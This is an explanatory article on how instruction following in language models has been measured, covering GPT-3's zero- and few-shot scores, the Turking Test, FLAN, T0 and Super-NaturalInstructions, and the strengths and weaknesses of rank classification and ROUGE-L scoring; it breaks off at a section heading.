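# How instruction following in language models has been measured, from unseen NLP tasks to constraints in chat

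## What does a test of instruction following have to decide?

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a written request asks. Researchers began testing for it around 2020. In 2021 and 2022, a model counted as following instructions if it could do a kind of language-processing task that was missing from its training, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, given only a written description of the task. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the phrase came to mean answering users' requests well, and a little later it also meant obeying explicit conditions such as a word limit. A model that does well on one of these tests can do badly on another, so it helps to know what a test involves before reading its scores.

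### Pretraining, prompts and instruction tuning

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers pretrain it by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve its predictions of the next token, a word or piece of one, across a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was pretrained on 300 billion tokens.

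A person writes a prompt and such a model continues it. The model treats a request in the prompt like any other text, so the request works if a good answer happens to be a likely continuation. A likely continuation of a question on a web page may well be another question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

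Before GPT-3 the usual remedy was fine-tuning, or further training on labelled examples of a single task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They left the model's parameters unchanged and specified each task entirely in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction but no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt adds some, usually between 10 and 100, because that is how many fit into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 can take in at once. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls both in-context learning, because whatever the model picks up about the task comes from the prompt.

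Instruction tuning is further training of a pretrained model on many tasks, each phrased as a written instruction. Like fine-tuning, it changes the model's parameters, but the training tasks need not be useful in themselves. The training is meant to teach the model to follow instructions in general, including those for tasks outside the training set.

### The gap in GPT-3's scores

That hope arose because GPT-3 did much worse on several tasks with a description than with examples, as these accuracies (in percent) show. The CB figures come from Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, and the rest from Brown and colleagues.

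| Dataset | What it asks for | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | Facts, from memory | 14.4 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions | Facts, from memory | 14.6 | 29.9 |
| CB | Whether a statement follows from a passage | 46.4 | 82.1 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia, from memory | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| HellaSwag | The best ending for a text | 78.9 | 79.3 |

The CB validation set has only 56 items, so the large jump in accuracy is from 26 right answers to 46. The gap is also far from universal. On HellaSwag, where the task is already close to continuing a text, examples made almost no difference.

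Examples helped GPT-3 a lot on WebQuestions but little on TriviaQA, though both ask for facts. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike what GPT-3 had seen in pretraining. Wei and colleagues similarly suggested that models generally do worse without examples because such prompts may look too little like pretraining text.

LAMBADA, a dataset that asks for the last word of a passage, shows one effect of examples more clearly. A plain language model can't tell that the passage should end there, so it also gives probability to longer continuations. When Brown and colleagues rewrote the items as fill-in-the-blank sentences and put several solved ones in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, but with a single solved item it fell to 72.5%. So part of GPT-3's difficulty in the zero-shot setting, where it saw no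 examples, was not knowing what form the answer should take. Brown and colleagues concede that zero-shot use is sometimes unfairly hard, since even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash would have to guess which columns to include.

In 2021, researchers tested whether training could enable a model to do a task from a description alone. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, suspected that GPT-3's zero-shot ability came largely from tasks that happen to appear in web text, such as pages that list trivia questions with their answers. If so, deliberate training on many tasks might produce the same ability in a much smaller model. The two best-known attempts were their model, T0, and FLAN, by Wei and colleagues.

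### Three choices

Anyone who builds a test of instruction following has to decide where the requests come from, what about them must be new to the model, and what to score.

The easiest source of requests is an existing research dataset. A researcher writes a template, which is a fixed wording with gaps, and a program fills the gaps with the dataset's items. One of Sanh and colleagues' templates asks whether, if a given premise is true, a given hypothesis is also true. A single template can produce thousands of requests with known answers, but only for tasks that already have a dataset. Ouyang and colleagues instead used prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's service. Researchers can also write new requests for a test. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) did this for the benchmark IFEval, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, by attaching constraints to ordinary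 requests. A constraint is a requirement on the form or content of the response, such as a length limit, added to the main request.

Something in the test must be new to the model, or a high score may reflect only practice. Wei and colleagues made the type of task new by removing every dataset of that type from the instruction tuning. This is stricter than removing only the dataset that supplies the test items, because a model trained on nine datasets of film reviews will probably cope with a tenth. Ouyang and colleagues made the users new by taking test prompts from customers who were absent from the training data, though those customers may well have asked for familiar things. The wording can also be new, and Sanh and colleagues tested each dataset with several prompt templates and reported the median score and the spread. A developer can also make the constraint new, for example by training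 a model on word limits and then testing it on a ban on commas.

In all these cases, "new" means new relative to the training that follows pretraining. Pretraining text is too large for anyone to keep a whole type of task out of it, and Brown and colleagues explicitly left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. Researchers can, however, search the pretraining text for the test items themselves, and several of these teams did.

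As for scoring, there are four common methods.

Rank classification suits tasks with a short list of possible answers. The tester reads no text from the model at all. A program computes the probability that the model gives to each listed answer, as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and counts the highest as the model's choice. (Longer answers have more factors in the product and so tend to come out lower. Brown and colleagues usually corrected for length, and Sanh and colleagues did not.)

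ROUGE-L scores text that a model writes by measuring its word overlap with a reference answer. It uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the output, and recall is the same length divided by the length of the reference. The usual score is the harmonic mean of the two, on a scale from 0 to 100. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) chose ROUGE-L over rank classification in *Super-NaturalInstructions* because they thought free writing was a more realistic test and did not rely on a list of answers. They warn that a model can score well on tasks like error correction by copying its input.

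A preference is a judgment by a person or a second language model (an LLM judge) that one response is better than another. Either can judge responses to almost any request. Zhou and colleagues object that people are slow and expensive, and that the quality of a model's judgment depends on the model. They prefer to check responses with a short program, which limits them to constraints such as word counts and rules out ones such as a funny tone.

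### One request, two failures

Suppose we ask a language model whether the sentence "There are animals outdoors" follows from the sentence "Two dogs are running through a field", and tell it to answer in one word, yes or no.

NLP researchers call this kind of task natural language inference, or entailment. It comes from their datasets, and few people would ask a chatbot to do it on their own. But it makes a good held-out task, meaning one that testers leave out of instruction tuning to see whether the model can generalize to it. Sanh and colleagues held it out because most people find it intuitive without ever having been trained in it.

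The meaning of a correct answer depends on what was new to the model. If its instruction tuning included no entailment data, a correct answer is some evidence that it can act on a description of an unfamiliar task. If the tuning included plenty of entailment data and only the person asking is new, the same answer shows that the model can do a familiar task when someone new words the request. Rewording an item can also change the question so that it no longer matches the answer key. One item in the GPT-3 paper gives a sentence about a bet on the top quark, then states that the top quark is the last of six kinds of quark in the standard theory, and ends "True or False?" The answer in the key is "False" because the first sentence does not establish the second, but a physicist who took the question at face value might well say "True".

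Two models might both fail the dogs example. One replies with a 39-word paragraph explaining that dogs are animals and fields are outdoors, and concludes that the answer is yes, while the other replies "No".

| What the test scores | The paragraph that concludes "yes" | The single word "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Rank classification | Correct, if "yes" is more probable than "no" | Wrong |
| ROUGE-L against the reference "yes" | 5 out of 100 | 0 out of 100 |
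| Preference | Depends on the rival response and the judge | Probably loses to any correct response |
| A program that checks for one word, "yes" or "no" | Fails | Passes |

Rank classification detects the wrong answer but not the paragraph. Suppose the first model gives a probability of 2% to "yes", 1% to "no" and 97% to other openings (the numbers are invented). Rank classification marks it correct because "yes" is more likely than "no", even though the model will almost never answer in one word. The method can also mark a model wrong when "yes" is the correct answer and the model would usually give it. Wei and colleagues point out that a model may divide its probability among many ways of saying yes, so that the bare word "yes" is less likely than "no" even though an affirmative answer is more likely overall.

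The program has the opposite weakness. It rejects the paragraph but passes the second model's reply, which is short and well formed but false.

ROUGE-L penalises both, but its score doesn't show which fault a reply has. A reply of n words that contains "yes" once has a precision of 1/n and a recall of 1, which gives a score out of 100 of 200/(n + 1), or 5 for 39 words. A 39-word paragraph that used the word "yes" in passing and concluded "no" would also get 5. Exact match with "yes" is no more informative, since both models score zero. Preference results depend heavily on which replies are compared. Many judges shown these two replies side by side would pick the paragraph, and the result would not show that it broke the constraint.

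### The Turking Test

An early test of a model on instructions meant for people separated these two kinds of failure. In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) took the guidelines that crowdworkers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk ("turkers") had followed to write the items of three well-known datasets. They adapted the guidelines to plain text and gave them to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. For SNLI, an entailment dataset, the model had to read a photo caption and write one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For SQuAD and NewsQA, it had to write questions about a passage or about the highlights of a news story. Ten college graduates judged the outputs, 500 for each dataset.

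GPT-2 followed the instructions correctly in two of its outputs for SNLI (0.4%), one for SQuAD (0.2%) and 21 for NewsQA (4.2%).

Efrat and Levy then asked how often an output at least had the right form, meaning that it would have been correct for some other caption or passage. The shares were 12%, 6% and 22% in samples of 50. Of the rest, some continued the passage and others continued the instructions. The NewsQA guidelines forbid questions with "why" and some with "how", and 49% of the outputs contained one.

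The model also did poorly on simpler requests. It succeeded 9% of the time when asked to list all the nouns in a sentence, and 3.5% of the time when the request added a condition, such as only plural nouns that start with a vowel. When asked for the nth word of a sentence, it succeeded 2% of the time, less than the 6.4% it would have scored by always writing "the".

These results came from generous marking. The judges ignored any introduction before the answer and accepted an output if its beginning was valid, whatever came after. A reply to the question about the dogs that opened with "Yes" and ran on for a page would have passed. Efrat and Levy needed this allowance because GPT-2 rarely stopped on its own, but a later test with a word limit would count the surplus text as a failure.

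The result is for GPT-2, a small model with no instruction tuning. It has 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. Efrat and Levy asked OpenAI for access to GPT-3 in June 2020 but didn't get it in time. They still thought instructions were worth pursuing, because an instruction can include examples and can also state outright what the model must not do, which examples can only hint at. They wrote that a larger model, or one trained on instructional language, might do better, but that models might also need some connection to the world beyond text. Within about a year, FLAN and T0 tested that kind of training.

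## How did FLAN and T0 test models on tasks they had not been trained on?

Google Research released FLAN in September 2021, and BigScience, an open research project of about 600 people, released T0 a month later. Both teams rewrote existing datasets as instructions, tuned a model on most of them, and tested it on the types of task they had left out. They differed in how they handled the wording of prompts and how they divided tasks into types, and they got opposite results for small models.

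### FLAN: a separate model for each withheld cluster

Wei and colleagues collected 62 public datasets and sorted them into 12 clusters by task type. Most clusters are standard NLP categories, such as translation, summarization, sentiment analysis and entailment. One miscellaneous cluster includes maths questions and a test of whether sentences are grammatical.

FLAN used ten handwritten templates for each dataset. Most reworded the original task, but up to three reversed it, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. During tuning, each item appeared in a randomly chosen template. Tuning used at most 30,000 items per dataset so that the largest datasets wouldn't dominate.

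Wei and colleagues started with LaMDA-PT, a Google model with 137 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. To test entailment, they tuned a copy of it on every task cluster except entailment. To test translation, they tuned a fresh copy of LaMDA-PT on every cluster except translation. FLAN is therefore a family of models, one for each withheld cluster, and no single model produced all of its published scores.

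Earlier work had often withheld only the dataset that supplied the test items, so models could still train on the same task using other datasets. FLAN's entailment cluster, for example, has seven datasets, including RTE and ANLI. If Wei and colleagues had withheld only RTE, the tuning would still have included almost 77,000 ANLI items for the same task, with different sentences.

They also withheld some related clusters from training. When they tested entailment, for instance, they left out paraphrase detection (deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing).

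### What FLAN's scores show

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. (The count rose by one after the first version of the paper, when Wei and colleagues retested FLAN on the TriviaQA questions that GPT-3 had actually answered.)

The count of 20 wins depends on the choice of template. For each dataset, it uses the template that scored best on a development set, a small batch of labelled items that researchers set aside for such choices. Wei and colleagues also report the mean score over the templates. On CB, the entailment dataset with 56 test items, FLAN's best template scored 83.9% and the mean was 64.1%, or about 47 and 36 correct answers. Both scores were above GPT-3's 46.4%.

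Picking the best template makes the comparison with GPT-3 fair, because Brown and colleagues had tuned GPT-3's prompts by hand. But it requires labelled items (50 for CB) from a task that is supposed to be new to the model. Someone who just types a request should expect performance closer to the mean across templates.

GPT-3 also differs from FLAN in size and pretraining data, so comparing FLAN with its own base model, LaMDA-PT, better isolates the effect of tuning. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, FLAN beat GPT-3 by a wide margin, but its mean score of 80.2% was slightly below the 81.0% LaMDA-PT scored before any tuning. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven datasets testing commonsense and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to). Scores rose from 79.5% to 92.2% on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, but fell from 57.0%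 to 56.4% on HellaSwag and from 68.3% to 67.3% on the pronoun dataset Winogrande. Wei and colleagues argue that many of these tasks amount to finishing a sentence, which a language model does anyway, so instructions are "largely redundant".

In this comparison, FLAN got plain instructions, while the untuned LaMDA-PT got GPT-3's prompts, which present a task as text to continue. LaMDA-PT got different prompts because it scored near zero on most writing tasks when given FLAN's instructions. For example, when asked to translate "The dog runs." into French, it wrote "The dog runs after the cat". The comparison seems reasonable if the question is whether tuning saves users the trouble of writing prompts like GPT-3's.

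Training on a wider variety of tasks improved performance on unseen ones. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues withheld three task clusters and added the other seven to the training one at a time. The average score on the withheld tasks rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and it hadn't levelled off by the seventh. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one added almost 10 points. The researchers were surprised that using ten templates per dataset instead of one added almost nothing, though models tuned without instructions did worse.

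### T0: one model and four withheld types

Sanh and colleagues put more effort into the wording of their prompts. They built a tool for writing templates and made an open call for contributors, and 36 people at 24 institutions responded. The resulting Public Pool of Prompts had 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets at publication. Each prompt had to be grammatical and make sense to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task, but the organisers also encouraged contributors to be creative. One prompt for paraphrase detection has the writer pose as an administrator of the question-and-answer site Quora deciding whether to merge two posts, whereas FLAN's instructions are typically a single plain sentence.

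T0 has 11 billion parameters and builds on T5, an earlier Google model. Sanh and colleagues tuned it on 39 datasets and withheld four types of task: entailment, coreference, sentence completion, and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). They then tested this one model on all four types, using 11 datasets. By contrast, the FLAN model tested on entailment had been trained on coreference and on choosing endings for stories.

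They refused to pick the best prompt for each dataset, on the grounds that this leaks information about the test. They report the median over all of a dataset's prompts, along with the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the scores and shows how much the wording matters. These are medians in percent for nine of the datasets, with a smaller version of T0 and the 11-billion-parameter T5 before tuning:

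| Dataset | Guessing | Untuned T5, 11B | T0, 3B | T0, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze (completion) | 50 | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| COPA (completion) | 50 | 55.0 | 74.9 | 90.8 |
| RTE (entailment) | 50 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 |
| CB (entailment) | 33 | 33.9 | 50.0 | 78.6 |
| WSC (coreference) | 50 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 50 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 |
| WiC (word sense) | 50 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 57.2 |
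| ANLI, round 1 (entailment) | 33 | 32.9 | 33.7 | 44.7 |
| HellaSwag (completion) | 25 | 27.7 | 27.5 | 33.7 |

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. If anything, the comparison disadvantages T0, because GPT-3 has only one published prompt per dataset. Sanh and colleagues tested ten RTE prompts on GPT-3 through OpenAI's service. The prompt from the GPT-3 paper scored 58.8%, below the published 63.5%, and the median of the other nine was 53.0%, close to chance. T0's median on the same ten prompts was 81.2%.

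T0 also improved with more prompts per dataset, contrary to FLAN's result. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median on 8 of the 11 test datasets and narrowed the interquartile range on 7. Adding prompts that reverse the task, for an average of about 8, raised the median on 9 and narrowed the range on 8. CB's median rose from 51% to 64% to 79% across these three settings, but CB has so few items that each increase represents only about eight more correct answers.

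T0 scored lower than GPT-3 on two datasets, Winogrande and HellaSwag. Following up on Wei and colleagues' idea about redundant instructions, Sanh and colleagues retested both datasets without instructions, so that the model only scored continuations of the text. The Winogrande score hardly changed, but the HellaSwag score rose from 33.65% to 57.93%, which was about the same as FLAN's and well below GPT-3's 78.9%.

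The HellaSwag result is awkward for the whole approach. Adding an instruction lowered the model's score by 24 points on a task it could partly do without one, so the low score reflects a failure to use the instruction more than an inability to recognise a good ending. T0+, a version whose training included HellaSwag, scored 85.8% with the instructions.

### Scoring by rank

Most of these scores come from rank classification, the comparison of the listed answers' probabilities. For an answer made of the tokens a₁, a₂, …, aₙ and a prompt x, the probability is

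P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

Suppose an entailment question allows three answers, "yes", "no" and "it's impossible to say", as FLAN's templates do for ANLI and CB. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Answer | Probability of each token | Product | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| no | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
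| it's impossible to say | 0.30, 0.40, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.097 | 0.56 |

By the product, the model's choice is "yes". The long answer scores slightly lower because its product has four factors, even though the model is three times as likely to begin with "it's" as with "yes". *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting* (Orlanski, 2022) gives the usual correction, which is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities. This is equivalent to comparing the geometric means in the last column, where the long answer scores clearly higher. The correction is also biased, since it favours long phrases whose later words are easy to predict. The same model with the same probabilities can therefore be marked right or wrong depending on which formula the tester picks.

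The invented model also gives 55% of its probability to openings that aren't on the list, such as "certainly" or "the passage". Some of those may be ways of saying yes. Wei and colleagues had noticed this weakness in the method, and they addressed it by adding the word OPTIONS and the permitted answers to the end of classification prompts. One of their CB prompts contains a woman's remark that she can't say she really enjoys riding her exercise bike. It asks whether we can conclude that she really enjoys it, and lists "Yes", "No" and "It's impossible to say". A model tuned on prompts like this learns to put its probability on the listed wordings.

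Listing the possible answers in the prompt seems to help T0 as well. Orlanski tested the 3-billion-parameter version on eight datasets, using 95 prompts from 20 tasks, and ranked the prompts from best to worst on each dataset. Prompts that listed the answers had a median rank of 33, against 52 for those that didn't. The prompts written for a dataset were the best ones for it in only one of the eight cases. On RTE, prompts borrowed from a maths dataset had a median accuracy of 73.3%, compared with 61.4% for RTE's own prompts.

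The suffix makes the ranking fairer, but ranking can't show whether a model would write a response in the wrong form, such as the paragraph about the dogs in the earlier example. T0's wins on entailment therefore show only that it gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. A person who asked it for "yes or no" might still have got some other response. Ouyang and colleagues later had people compare such models' written responses with those of InstructGPT.

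Sanh and colleagues also kept prompts that required explicit counting or numerical indexing out of T0's tests, replacing them with more natural versions. For example, a prompt might ask the model to copy an answer out of a passage instead of giving its start and end positions, as the original dataset required. That is sensible if the aim is to test language tasks in ordinary English. But later tests of instruction following rely heavily on limits on the number of words, sentences or bullet points, all of which involve counting.

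Two examples from Wei and colleagues hint that FLAN would have done badly on such requests. It failed to return the second word of a sentence, a version of the task that GPT-2 had failed in Efrat and Levy's test. When asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish. Wei and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often FLAN went wrong.

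### The disagreement over small models

Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. Tuning improved the two largest models' performance on withheld tasks but worsened that of the three smallest, which had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The researchers suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's entire capacity, whereas a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions.

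Sanh and colleagues found that tuning helped a model of 3 billion parameters on some datasets but not others. In the table above, the tuned 3B model is well ahead of the untuned T5 on StoryCloze, COPA, RTE and CB, and somewhat ahead on WSC. It is no better on the other four datasets or on the remaining two rounds of ANLI.

The T0 paper offered two explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the base models were of different types. FLAN's is a decoder-only model, which reads text from left to right and learns by predicting the next token. T0's base model, T5, is an encoder-decoder, in which one part reads the whole prompt in both directions and another writes the answer. It learns mainly by filling in gaps in a text, which is called masked language modelling. The second explanation was that T0's prompts were more varied.

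In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) pretrained several types of model with similar amounts of computation, tuned them all on T0's training data and tested them on T0's 11 test datasets, where guessing scores 41.7% on average. An encoder-decoder pretrained to fill in gaps in text scored highest, at 60.6%, while a decoder-only model pretrained to predict the next token scored 51.4%.

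So the type of model matters, but it can't fully explain the different results, because tuning also raised the decoder-only model's score, from 42.4% to 51.4%. That model had 4.8 billion parameters, within the range where tuning made FLAN's models worse.

One possible reason is that the baselines differed. On T0's prompts, the untuned model was already close to guessing, so its score could not fall much, while Wei and colleagues gave their untuned models GPT-3's prompts, which suit untuned models. Wang, Roberts and colleagues also used a set of prompts in GPT-3's style, and there the decoder-only model's score still rose from 44.2% to 50.4%. However, that set isn't a clean test of withheld tasks, because it includes a lot of question answering, which T0's training data covers, and three of its datasets are in that training data.

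Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) provide evidence on the prompts in *The Flan Collection*. They tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on different collections. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the model scored 41.4% after training on FLAN's data and 46.1% after training on the collection behind T0. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, it scored higher with FLAN's data, at 28.1% against 26.0%. The paper gives no score for the untuned model, but MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model scored far above that after training on FLAN's data, so the data evidently doesn't ruin a small model of T5's type.

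The idea about capacity looks the weakest of the three. When Longpre and colleagues tuned five sizes of T5 on up to 1,836 tasks, only the smallest model's MMLU score peaked before all the tasks had been added. The second smallest, with about 250 million parameters, was still improving at the end. If that model has the capacity for more than a thousand tasks, 40 tasks are unlikely to exhaust the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, unless decoder-only models are very different in this respect. None of these studies tuned the small LaMDA models on T0's prompts, which would be the most direct test.

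### Where does one task end?

All of these results depend on a judgment about which datasets belong together. Wei and colleagues admit "a degree of subjectivity" in their clusters, and Sanh and colleagues say, with examples, that the categories are fuzzy.

Both FLAN and the GPT-3 paper treat commonsense reasoning as a type of task, but Sanh and colleagues point out that datasets under this label range from intuitive physical knowledge to American cultural norms and graduate-level theorems. They found most of ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, hard to answer themselves. They grouped question-answering datasets by format, such as whether the prompt offers a choice of answers, though they conceded that grouping by content makes more sense in principle. (To most people, a history exam and a physics exam are different tasks even if both are multiple choice.) The format isn't always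 clear either, since the text of their appendix puts ARC under multiple-choice questions and the table of datasets about a page later puts it under closed-book questions.

The two teams disagreed about which tasks were too similar to entailment to include in training before testing a model on it. Two sentences that are paraphrases entail each other, so training a model to identify paraphrases might also teach it entailment. Wei and colleagues therefore left paraphrase tasks out of training when they tested FLAN on entailment. Sanh and colleagues kept them in T0's training. They argued that entailment only has to hold in one direction, and one of them read ANLI and RTE and found almost no entailed sentences that were also paraphrases. They also cited earlier evidence that training on a paraphrase dataset before RTE makes a model worse at RTE. They withheld sentence completion because they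 thought it might be too similar to entailment, though FLAN's entailment model was trained on it.

Some overlap between training and test tasks remained in both studies. Sanh and colleagues acknowledge that question-answering datasets may contain questions that are really about entailment or coreference, and that they could not inspect every dataset to remove them. A clear case in FLAN is a template for BoolQ that gives a passage, asks "Can we conclude that" something is so, and offers "yes" and "no". FLAN's entailment templates use almost the same wording. But BoolQ belongs to the reading comprehension cluster, which stayed in the training data when Wei and colleagues tested entailment. The model they tested had therefore probably been trained on many examples very similar to entailment, even though it had not been trained on any entailment dataset.

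One way around the problem is to test models on tasks that people have deliberately made unlike the usual ones. Sanh and colleagues tried 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of difficult tasks by many contributors. On 13 of them, at least one version of T0 beat all of Google's baseline language models. Some of the margins were small. T0 scored 51.8% on judging syllogisms, where guessing gives 50%.

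The number of tasks in a collection also depends on how a task is defined. Sanh and colleagues describe their 62 datasets as 12 tasks. An earlier collection, Natural Instructions, got 61 tasks out of only 9 datasets because it treats writing a question and writing a wrong answer to it as separate tasks. Longpre and colleagues, who merged many such collections, concluded that the definitions do not easily reduce to a single scheme and reported each collection's own count. When tasks are defined as narrowly as in Natural Instructions, a model that does well on an "unseen task" may have trained on other tasks made from the same dataset, which FLAN's rule would have forbidden.

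## What changed when Super-NaturalInstructions used long task definitions?

FLAN's instructions average 8.2 words. That is enough to ask whether one sentence follows from another, but not to explain what counts as following or how to write the answer. A group led by the Allen Institute for AI gave models longer instructions, like the guidelines given to people paid to do a task. Its first collection, Natural Instructions, came out a few months before FLAN, and the group expanded it into Super-NaturalInstructions in 2022.

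### Guidelines written for people

Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, obtained the guidelines that crowdworkers had followed to create nine datasets. Efrat and Levy had given GPT-2 whole guidelines of this sort, but Mishra and colleagues split them into single steps and made each step a task, for a total of 61. Some of these steps, such as combining two facts, rarely appear in benchmarks as separate tasks. Mishra and colleagues sorted each task's text into fixed fields, such as a definition, things to avoid, and examples of good and bad outputs with reasons. People who followed the resulting instructions got more than 96% of 240 items right.

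The team then fine-tuned BART, a model with 140 million parameters, on 49 tasks and tested it on the other 12. BART scored 32 on ROUGE-L with full instructions and 13 with none, while models trained on each task's own labelled data averaged 66. The score of 13 is a weak baseline because, without an instruction, the model has to infer the task from the input. Extra training tasks helped only the models that were given instructions, which is stronger evidence that the instructions mattered.

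GPT-3, which the team could not tune, scored 24 with the same instructions. This was lower than BART's score, even though GPT-3 is more than a thousand times the size of BART. When Mishra and colleagues removed the negative examples from the prompts, the ranking reversed, with BART rising to 35 and GPT-3 to 44.

The 12 test tasks were also fairly similar to the training tasks, because they came from the same six categories. When the team withheld the entire question-writing category, BART scored 17 on it and GPT-3 scored 33.

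### A larger collection and a stricter split

Wang and colleagues expanded the collection to 1,616 tasks of 76 types, in 55 languages, with the help of 88 contributors. Most types are familiar from NLP research, but contributors could also invent tasks, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string.

Every task in Super-NaturalInstructions has a definition, positive examples (inputs with correct outputs) and negative examples (inputs with incorrect outputs). Each example has a short explanation. The definitions average 56.6 words, about seven times the length of FLAN's instructions but less than half the average of 134.4 words in the first Natural Instructions.

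Much of the extra length specifies the form of the answer. For example, the definition for one entailment task requires the answer "1" if the second sentence follows from the first and "0" otherwise. A negative example for a pronoun task has the output "(A)", which is wrong only because the answer should be the letter without brackets.

Wang and colleagues withheld 12 types of task for testing. Six are mainly classification, including entailment and coreference, and six involve writing or extracting text, including titles and grammar correction. Because one dataset can supply many tasks, they also dropped any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task. The English track has 757 training tasks and 119 test tasks, with at most 100 items from each test task. Another 35 test tasks are in other languages.

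The withheld task types vary widely in how many tasks they contain. Of the 154 test tasks, 27 are entailment tasks and only one is a grammar correction task. Four of the entailment tasks were made from a single dataset.

### How ROUGE-L scores an answer

Wang and colleagues needed one score that would work for a label like "0" as well as for a headline. They chose ROUGE-L, which Lin, in *ROUGE*, had proposed in 2004 for judging summaries. Let X be a reference answer of m words and Y an output of n words, and let LCS(X, Y) be the length of their longest common subsequence. Then

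R = LCS(X, Y) / m

P = LCS(X, Y) / n

F = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P).

R is recall, P is precision, and β sets the weight given to recall. When β = 1, F is the harmonic mean of R and P, which simplifies to 2 × LCS(X, Y) / (m + n).

In one test item, the model has to write a title for a news story, and the reference is "Hillary Clinton calls for gun control after Las Vegas shooting", which has ten words. Suppose a model writes "Clinton urges tighter gun control", which has five. The longest common subsequence is "Clinton gun control", so recall is 3/10 and precision is 3/5. The score is (2 × 3)/(10 + 5), or 40 out of 100, though an editor might be happy with either title.

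Copying can do better than that. Another task is to tidy up a question in which the speaker stumbles:

- **Reference:** "What describes the proportionality of acceleration to force and mass?"
- **Input:** the same ten words after a false start of six, "What kind of, no hold up".

A model that returns the 16-word input unchanged has not done the task, but it scores 2 × 10/26, or 77 out of 100, because the input contains all ten words of the reference in order. A model that writes the fluent question "Which law describes how acceleration relates to force and mass?" scores 60.

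Copying the input scores only 14.2 across all the English test tasks, so the weakness affects scores on a few types of task much more than it affects the average score. On tasks with one-word labels, ROUGE-L is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An overall score of 62 mixes accuracy with word overlap and doesn't mean that 62% of the answers were right. A reasonable answer can also score zero, as "sponge" does for the analogy "cut: knife. wash: ?", because the benchmark accepts only soap, washcloth, detergent and rag.

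### The scores

Wang and colleagues tuned T5 on the 757 English training tasks and called the result Tk-Instruct. These are the ROUGE-L scores on the 119 English test tasks:

| Method | Parameters | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | – | 14.2 |
| Copying the output of an example | – | 28.5 |
| T5, without instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
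| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5, trained on the test tasks themselves | 11 billion | 74.3 |

The last row is an estimate of what is achievable. That model was trained on 1,000 labelled items from each test task, none of which were in the test.

Every model's prompt contained the definition and two positive examples, so none of these results were zero-shot. A model could pick up the task, or at least the form of the answer, from the examples. A 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct scored 54.3 with the examples and 45.0 when both training and testing used definitions alone. The scores therefore aren't comparable with the zero-shot results of FLAN and T0, which also came mostly from ranking listed answers.

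Tk-Instruct's ten-point lead over InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, is also specific to this kind of test. When people judged responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers, they preferred InstructGPT to models tuned on FLAN's and T0's data. To save money, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-3 and InstructGPT on only 20 items per task. They also couldn't tell whether InstructGPT's unpublished training data overlapped with the test.

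Super-NaturalInstructions checked ROUGE-L against human judgment by showing crowdworkers a model's output next to the reference answer and asking which was better. Each method's human score was the percentage of its outputs that beat or tied the reference. Tk-Instruct scored 77%, and across the methods compared, the human scores and ROUGE-L scores had a correlation of 0.998.

That figure is less conclusive than it sounds. It is a correlation between averages for several methods that range from poor to good, and many crude measures would rank such methods correctly. It is weak evidence that ROUGE-L accurately scores a single answer or a single type of task. The sample was 60 English tasks with ten items each, and one person judged each item.

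### Why did T0 do so badly?

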